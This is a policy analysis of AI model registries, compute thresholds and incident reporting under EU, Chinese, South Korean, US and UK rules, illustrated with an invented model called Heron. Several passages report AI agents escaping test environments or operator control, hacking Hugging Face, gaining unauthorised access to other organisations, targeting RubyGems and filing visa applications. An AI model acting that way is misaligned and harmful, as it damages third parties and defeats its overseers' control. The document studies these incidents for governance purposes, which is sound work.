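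Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under EU rules, anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run counts as part of the same model. The one-third compute test applies only to other companies that modify it. All three versions of Heron would therefore count as one model in the EU. California asks for a new report on any "substantially modified version", which leaves more to judgement.

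The compute used for an update is a poor guide to how much the update matters, because a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort updates by method. New instructions and light fine-tuning would count as insubstantial, while heavy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback would count as substantial. The type of data used could also be a trigger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that this would target the riskiest fine-tuning, but that weapons data can be hard to separate from ordinary biology data.

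*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. A tester could compare the two versions' scores for each ability, or their answers to each question. The second comparison can detect changes that the scores hide, since two versions may get the same number of questions right but not the same ones. The paper leaves the threshold for a new model to lawmakers. A registrar can apply a compute rule with simple arithmetic, but a behaviour rule needs a technical institute with access to both versions.

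### An incident and a withdrawal

In the summer an AI agent running on Heron 1.2 escapes its operator's control and disables a hospital's computers, injuring patients. The developer files an incident report. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, the New York form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file a report.

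The registry makes this short report more useful because the holder can look up the emergency contact, the cloud provider and the developer's own plan for such events in Heron's entry. The holder may not be able to find other customers at risk, though. *AICat* (2025) notes that entries in the EU's database of high-risk AI systems need not name the model inside them, so a search for products built on Heron would find nothing. To warn those customers, the holder needs a link between each system's entry and the entry for its model.

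When the developer withdraws version 1.2, it changes the version's status in the entry. The holder should keep the record, because investigators may need it and customers may still have copies of the model. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct every entry twice a year, since a company might weaken the security around an old model or open new ways to use it. They rejected the quarterly updates that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 because they thought these would be a constant burden and add little.

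### Systems that change every week

Most real products have a more complicated history than Heron. A service such as ChatGPT combines several models with filters on inputs and outputs, and its developer may change any of them at any time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) suggests that registries could track such systems but says it is unclear what they should store and how anyone could verify it.

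*AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry for AI agents, partly answers the first question by separating information that must never change from information that may. Each version has a fixed description and a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The version's status and test results are kept in a separate record that can be updated. A government registry could do the same for Heron and store a hash of the weights without holding the weights themselves. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds a parts list, with the version of each component and a history of changes.

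*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes a German proposal by Lorenz for "bitemporal" records, which keep both the date of a change and the date it was entered in the register. An investigator could then see what officials knew on the day of an accident.

To keep the log readable, the holder has to separate small changes from large ones. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) offers one test based on how easily a developer can undo the change. A developer can restore the old system at once by removing an added module, but needs a saved copy to undo a change to the whole model. A new model trained to imitate Heron may need its own entry.

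A developer that retrains a model frequently could register its retraining method in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the FDA already allows this for medical devices. A maker can get approval for a plan of future changes, and updates that follow the plan and meet its criteria need no new application. Setting such criteria is difficult for general-purpose models. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will arrive soon. Without one, the developer would have to test every update after making it.

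Verification remains mostly unsolved. A matching hash proves that the file an inspector examines is the registered one, but not that the servers answering customers run that file with the registered filters switched on. Confirming that requires inspectors with access to the servers, or hardware that can securely report what it is running.

### Objections to registries

The objection about theft is well founded. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. They respond by proposing that the registry collect less, but their proposed entry still includes test results and descriptions of security. The registry could reduce the risk further by storing only a summary and a hash of each such document and leaving the document with the developer.

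Critics also fear that registration will lead to licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door", yet they list licences, compulsory off-switches and pauses in development among the policies it could support. The legal difference is whether the registry's holder can refuse a complete and truthful filing. If it can't, developers need only inform the government. Even then, if using unregistered models is banned, the holder could delay releases by processing filings slowly. Making registration take effect on receipt would prevent this.

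Existing registers partly support the complaint that registers are burdensome and reveal little. Canada's first government-wide register, published in November 2025, lists more than 400 AI systems in over 40 federal institutions, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) argues that the way officials classify systems determines what counts as AI. In May 2026, only two-thirds of the entries in a similar German register described systems in operation. These registers cover governments' own tools, many of them minor. A register of frontier models would have far fewer and more important entries, but their descriptions could also be outdated or vague if nobody checked them.

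*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models change too fast to be the basis of regulation and that governments should instead oversee the companies, including their internal models and research practices. New York has partly adopted this approach. Under the law set out in the State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers will register themselves, their owners and three contacts, and renew every two years or when something material changes. Such a register is easy to keep current, and none of Heron's updates would require a new filing. But officials would not learn from it that Heron existed, so they would still need model records to know what to test or which version had caused an accident.

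## Registration required by law in the European Union, China and South Korea

No government runs a registry as complete as the one McKernon and colleagues designed, but three require companies by law to file some of the information it would contain. The European Union requires a notice for every general-purpose model that passes a compute threshold. China requires companies to file the algorithms and AI services they offer to the public, whatever their size. South Korea requires safety reports from the developers of very large models.

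### How a model enters the EU's records

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must give notice within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice must include information proving that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. For Heron, the invented model, the two weeks would start before training.

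Article 52 gives the Commission no power to refuse the notice, and the developer can continue training without waiting for an answer.

With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. For example, it might show that it trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on poor data and that the model is far less capable than the leading ones. The developer bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

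If the Commission finds a model that a company should have reported but didn't, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model below the threshold that has an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The criteria include capability test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to a Commission Q&A document. This route could reach small models trained to imitate large ones, which the compute count misses. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds its decision, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

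The European Commission may change the threshold. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review", and the Commission can amend it without a new law. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, provides for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. A change could greatly affect the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 by about two-thirds.

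### The list and the database

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. The article sets no deadline for first publication and does not specify what an entry must contain, so a bare list of names would satisfy it.

In September 2026 the Commission also would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing the German technology site heise. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the name of a model that anyone can already buy, though it is a good one when the model is still in training.

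Without the list, outsiders can't check whether a developer has filed. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wanted customers to enforce registration by refusing to buy unregistered models, but European customers have no official record to check. Rival developers and researchers, who might notice an omission, don't have one either.

The EU database of high-risk AI systems is separate from this list, though people sometimes confuse the two. The database covers finished products for sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers, including small firms, must register them before sale, and most of the entries will be public. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, so a model alone does not qualify. A company could therefore train the largest model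 in the world and notify the AI Office without ever making an entry in the database.

The database will also take longer to fill. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine companies for giving false or incomplete answers to its requests, as well as for not answering.

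The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, finds them less simple than their title suggests. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests show that the Office now expects companies to have classified their models, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

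In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the European Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It sent no safety request to some leading developers because it was already in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

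Virkkunen did not list training compute among the topics. The Office has the power to ask for a developer's calculation and compare it with chip records, but its first public use of that power concerned security and copyright. No public information so far shows that it has checked a compute figure.

In October the Office looked into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw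 or even recall AI models", a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters in September.

The Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP during 2026, although some will never reach Europe. The unit may be large enough to read notices and repeat calculations, but it is small for testing models, investigating accidents and challenging the legal departments of some of the world's richest companies at the same time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the criticism the Commission faced by October over the pace and resources of enforcement. In November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

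Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post", and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did report the hack to the Office under the Act, so the complaint can at most be that the blog post came before the report.

A later case better supports Benifei's wider point. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed it had received no formal incident report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into an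 improvised discussion forum.

The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. A company that reads the phrase narrowly can believe it is complying while the Office hears about most accidents from outsiders. The Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public and companies that build on other developers' models. These could give it evidence that does not depend on the developer's judgement, as cloud records could for compute.

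### Whether the Act covers models used only inside a company

The Hugging Face case raised the question of whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them, which matters even more for registration than for incident reporting. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. If the Act does not apply to such models, their developers have no duty to notify the Commission of them.

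The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on its definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, combines three of them. The definition of a "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. On this reading, a developer that keeps a model in its laboratory is not yet a provider and has no duties for that model, however much compute it used. The analysis treats this as a structural gap, left by lawmakers who had finished products in mind.

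Andrš argues that companies can't assume the law exempts models they use only in-house. Recital 97 partly supports this, since it exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. Internal use that fails either condition may therefore be covered. For example, a model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe might be essential to that product, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers might affect the rights of people whose data are stored there. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

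The timing of the notice also suggests that duties can apply before release. Developers must file when they learn that a model will pass the threshold, which usually happens before they have placed anything on the market. Such early notice would make little sense otherwise. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that early notice concerns only models that the developer intends to release. The recital's last sentence on the subject also supports the narrow reading, since it repeats the exclusion for research before release. In addition, recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

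The case for the broad reading is stronger when staff use a model every day than when they only test it briefly. Four months of routine work on the company's software, as in Heron's case, is hard to describe as prototyping. But even the broad reading requires some link to the EU. If a developer in California uses a model only for its own research and sells nothing made with it in Europe, the Commission has little basis for demanding a notice.

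The dispute also affects incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The hack involved OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as well as the internal one. An accident involving only an unreleased model would be harder to bring under the Act.

While the question is open, the Office can ask about internal models indirectly. A company that sells one large model in Europe must manage that model's risks, and the Office can ask how the company secures and tests its models in general. Virkkunen said that the first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The answers may describe internal models that the company never notified the Office about. This gives the Office some information about large developers that sell in Europe, but none about companies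 with no product there.

### China's filing systems

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, receives the filings. It is also responsible for controlling what people can read and post online, and its AI records developed from that work. Its powers come from rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Under both, the test is whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

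| Procedure | Who files | When | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Companies whose algorithms recommend, rank or generate content for the public | Within ten working days of launch | Type of algorithm, purpose and a self-assessment of its risks | Name, company, filing number and a short description |
| Generative AI filing | Companies that offer their own or an adapted model to the public | Before launch | Sources of training data, safety tests, blocked keywords and user terms | Service, company, place and date of filing |
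| Generative AI registration | Companies whose apps call a model that has already been filed | Before launch | A shorter set of documents, which the provincial office handles | App, company and the filed model it uses |

A company that wants to offer a chatbot applies to the CAC's office in its province. The provincial office examines the documents, usually tests the service, and then passes the application to the national office. The regulation calls this a filing, but in practice a company can't launch without it, so the procedure is closer to a licence than anything in the EU's rules for models.

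A 2024 technical standard shows what the reviewers look for. The company must check at least 4,000 random items of its training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must sample at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and 90 percent of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every political subject. China turned these requirements into a national standard in 2025 without changing their general approach.

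China's records have grown quickly. The CAC counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 at the end of 2025, along with more than 400 registered apps. Its separate lists of algorithms that generate or alter text, images and sound had more than 3,000 entries by mid-2025. China publishes far more entries than the EU. It also requires an app to show its users which filed model it relies on, a link between product and model that the EU's high-risk database lacks.

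China's long list of services can still omit frontier models, because the generative AI rules exempt research and internal use that does not serve the Chinese public. A company that trains a small model with 10^22 FLOP and offers it to the public as a travel guide must file, but a company that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and uses it only for research need not. Officials may learn something about a model's size and the computers behind it from the application, but no duty depends on the amount of compute.

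The tests also check whether a model gives acceptable answers on subjects such as politics and privacy, not whether it has dangerous abilities such as finding unknown flaws in software. The CAC could add tests for such abilities, and it already has the offices, the legal authority and the companies' attention. To turn its system into compute reporting, it would also need a compute threshold, a method of counting compute and a requirement that companies file before training, even if they don't plan a public service.

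### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, administered by the Ministry of Science and ICT, took effect on 22 January 2026. The government's decree for the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, ten times the EU's. Unlike the EU, South Korea treats compute as only one of several conditions. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

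A company whose system meets all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, and must be ready to detect and respond to accidents. It then submits the results to the ministry in a safety report, from which officials can learn that a model exists and roughly how its developer manages it. The Act does not create a public list of large models or require notice of a planned training run.

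When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world yet met its conditions. That would be hard to explain if compute were the only condition, since Kumar and Manning's median estimate was that seven released models had passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. The other conditions may have excluded those models, or officials may have lacked information, because the ministry receives no separate notice of a model's training compute. Each company decides for itself whether it meets the conditions, and the ministry may never learn of a wrong decision.

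The ministry has chosen gentle enforcement, announcing that it would impose no fines for at least the first year and would spend that time on guidance. It can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and for the duties on large models it applies only if the company ignores such an order. A leading developer spends more than that on computing in minutes. The law relies on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government, which is probably a stronger incentive for Korean firms than for foreign ones.

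### The three holders against the six tests

| Test | EU AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China | South Korean ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand and punish | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover; can remove a model from the market | Can keep a service from launching | Can order corrections; very small fines, suspended at first |
| Technical skill | Small evaluation unit, with outside scientists | Long experience of content tests; little public evidence on compute | Can draw on a national AI safety institute |
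| Protection of secrets | Legal duty of confidentiality; many files stay with the company | Detailed files on domestic companies | Few sensitive files so far |
| Coverage | Large models sold in the EU; internal ones in dispute | Public services in China, of any size | Perhaps no models yet |
| Speed of revision | Commission can amend the threshold | No compute threshold; standards change by official decision | Government can amend its decree |
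| Acceptance by other states | Resistance from Washington | Unlikely among rivals | Little tested |

The EU comes closest to having an institution that can collect and hold compute reports, because its law combines a compute threshold with early notice and serious fines. Its main weakness is capacity, which more funding could partly fix. The Cyberspace Administration of China has an established filing system, but it collects the wrong information for compute reporting. South Korea has a threshold but would need to change its law or decree to receive notices early enough to check who has passed it.

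The EU limits the risk to developers' secrets by asking for little at first. A notice has to show only that a model passes the threshold, and the developer keeps the fuller documentation until the Office requests it. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Act's chapter on these models, confirms that the Act's confidentiality rules cover trade secrets in those documents. But those rules do not protect the documents from foreign intelligence services.

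All three governments can revise their rules faster than a parliament can pass a law, but knowing when to revise them is harder. The EU's AI Office will receive a compute figure for each notified model, so it can see how quickly the figures rise. The Korean ministry learns only about models already above its threshold, so it can't see how many are just below.

Whether a registry is accepted abroad depends on what its holder requires of foreign companies. Other governments have little reason to object if the CAC reviews a chatbot that a Chinese company offers in China. The EU's rules apply to American companies with trade secrets and political influence, and Virkkunen has acknowledged the US government's opposition to international AI regulation. The companies have still sent documents to the EU, some voluntarily, which suggests that access to the European market matters more to them than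 their government's disapproval.

### What each can learn about models trained abroad

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU. An American company that trains Heron in Texas and plans to sell it in Europe must therefore notify the Commission. Because the same rule applies to Chinese developers, the AI Office could receive a training compute figure for a Chinese model even if the CAC didn't ask for one when it approved the chatbot built on that model.

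Checking the compute figure is harder. The AI Office can demand access to the model's source code or to the model itself through a technical interface, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models give the Office no express right to inspect a data centre in Texas. The Office can test what Heron does, but it must rely on documents for how much compute went into the model unless the American government or a cloud provider helps.

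The CAC would learn about Heron only if someone tried to offer it to the Chinese public. This is unlikely because, under the 2024 standard, companies building on someone else's model were to use one already filed, and the filed models are overwhelmingly Chinese. The CAC's records therefore contain almost nothing about frontier models made elsewhere.

South Korea's approach falls between these two. A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had worldwide revenue of more than 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI service sales of more than 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily users in Korea over three months. The representative must submit the safety results for any model that meets the conditions. The leading American developers are large enough to need a representative, so the ministry can ask one about Heron, provided it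 knows there is something to ask about.

If the company in Texas keeps Heron for its own research, the EU, China and South Korea are unlikely to receive a notice, and only the United States could send inspectors to the building. The EU might claim it was owed a notice if Heron's work proved essential to a product sold in Europe, but it would first have to learn that Heron existed.

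## Reporting in the United States and the United Kingdom

President Biden's October 2023 executive order would have required the developer training Heron in Texas to report the training run to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The federal government has since gained more influence over when companies release their models, but it no longer requires them to report how much compute they use.

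### The federal reporting duty of 2023

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries important to national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of reports.

The first, on models, required a company to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The company had to describe its training plans and its defences against theft, say who owned and held the model's weights, and hand over the results of its safety tests.

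Under the second, the owner of a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total power. A cluster qualified if it was in one data centre, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is equivalent to 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

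Each report covered cases that the other missed. A developer with 30,000 of these chips did not have to report its cluster, but it could pass the model threshold in just over three months and would then have to report the model. A company that owned 100,000 chips had to report the cluster even if it only rented them out and never trained models itself.

Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls. After a pilot survey, BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. Officials would therefore learn of a planned run three to six months before it began, if the developer had planned that far ahead. BIS expected the rule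 to cover no more than 15 companies.

Critics in Congress and industry argued that a law about defence supplies did not authorise routine reports from software developers. No court settled the question, because Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished the rule. The Act's maximum fine for wilfully refusing to answer was $10,000, a small sum for a large company, though an individual could also face a year in prison.

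The episode shows a drawback of basing reporting duties on a president's order. Biden's officials put their first thresholds into force immediately, without waiting for Congress, but the next president could cancel them just as quickly. A future president could also restart the reports by order.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the lead. They consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

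Under the order, Heron's developer could ask the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". Officials would measure its hacking ability with a classified test, and the director of the NSA would decide whether Heron passed a classified threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

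A May draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days in the signed order come before release to the partners, not to the public, and that the order does not limit how long the partners' exclusive access may last. A developer and the government could therefore agree never to release a model more widely.

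| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participation** | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| **Trigger** | Training compute or cluster size | Hacking ability, against a secret threshold |
| **Timing** | Before and during training | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| **What officials receive** | Written reports | Access to the model |
| **Main recipient** | Commerce Department | NSA and several other agencies |

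The 2026 order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it invokes no law that would let officials require a developer to hand over a model. It also creates no compute reporting system or model registry. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it only for its own research and have no duty to tell anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers do not take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

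The new approach is stronger in one respect, because it measures a dangerous ability directly, while the 2023 order used compute as a proxy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order, and one that a compulsory system would need anyway. But officials can test only existing models that developers have brought to them. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute to identify the models that deserve closer scrutiny. The United States now has a way to scrutinize models but lacks that earlier step for identifying them.

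### What is known of the unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the details with AI developers. They finished at the start of August, and on 4 August the White House went through the resulting framework with a small group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish it. The benchmark and threshold are classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework itself.

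Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies will carry out the reviews. Companies should submit models that are close to launch, not early versions.

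That last detail makes the framework less useful for early warning. Heron's developer would submit the model after months of training and four months of internal use, when the best time to improve its security had passed. The framework may also interrupt internal use. Submitted models reportedly go into high-security environments that log all access, and the company's own employees would have limited access during the review. The developer might therefore have to stop using Heron for research for up to 30 days.

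Companies had some influence on the terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Smaller developers did not get to review the draft. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that firms that were not briefed will stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them.

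The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. This excludes the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though their developers would be unlikely to submit them voluntarily. It also excludes American open-weight models, for which review before release matters most.

The case for keeping the test secret is reasonable. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which abilities American officials fear. These reasons hardly apply to the rest of the framework, such as who reviews a model, how officials protect it and how they choose trusted partners. Without those details, a customer or a rival company cannot check whether a developer took part.

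### Whether the review works as a licence

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for general use that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* reports that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Officials cited national security and a flaw that might let adversaries get around the model's safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Access returned only after weeks of negotiation.

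On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to limit the release. It launched the model broadly in July, after the administration approved. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step creates one. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a request from the White House as optional. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

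The White House rejects the description. One official told CNBC that participation is voluntary and that the government does not approve releases. According to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the same CNBC report found that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners they give early access to their most powerful models.

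The order's wording does not settle the dispute. It says that nothing "in this section" authorises a licence, which leaves the government free to use other laws, such as export controls, which carry serious penalties. But Commerce acted against Fable after its launch, which is more like recalling a product than refusing a permit. The public evidence also comes from only two companies in a single summer, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to please the government. A large American developer probably now needs the administration's goodwill to release its best model, without the known standard and clear way to appeal that a formal licence would usually provide. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

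In the summer of 2026, the federal government came close to licensing AI models without having a registry. This weakens a common objection to model registries, that registration will lead to licensing. The lack of a registry did not protect developers, and officials still have no complete record of the models whose release they try to control.

### The task force and incident reports

In October, Trump created a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Within a week, the body told all AI companies they must report and fix security incidents involving their models.

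The demand came after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that ignore it. Washington has not said how it would enforce the demand. The EU has serious fines, but a dispute there over unreleased models remains unsettled.

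The task force's other work is still at an early stage. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-October that it had started work with a 120-day deadline, which would fall in February 2027. In November, the task force discussed asking critical industries to report cyberattacks carried out with AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The US law behind cyber information-sharing was about to expire at the time. On 3 December, the task force's leaders and AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor.

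The US Federal Trade Commission has long had the power to order companies to file special reports, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to question Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about their partnerships, which included large commitments to buy computing power. It could ask for compute totals in the same way. But such orders suit a single study better than a permanent record, because the commission has to draft and justify each round of questions.

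### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain instead began by building technical expertise. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's researchers test leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Developers give it access by agreement, because no British law requires them to hand over a model or report training compute. The government would rather use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law.

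The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). A senior official said the request was made "Because they're American companies" and was meant to secure American systems before partners got access. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The institute's director acknowledged that it lacked access, which it had no power to demand.

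The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report that appears in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published two days after the Telegraph's report, still lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

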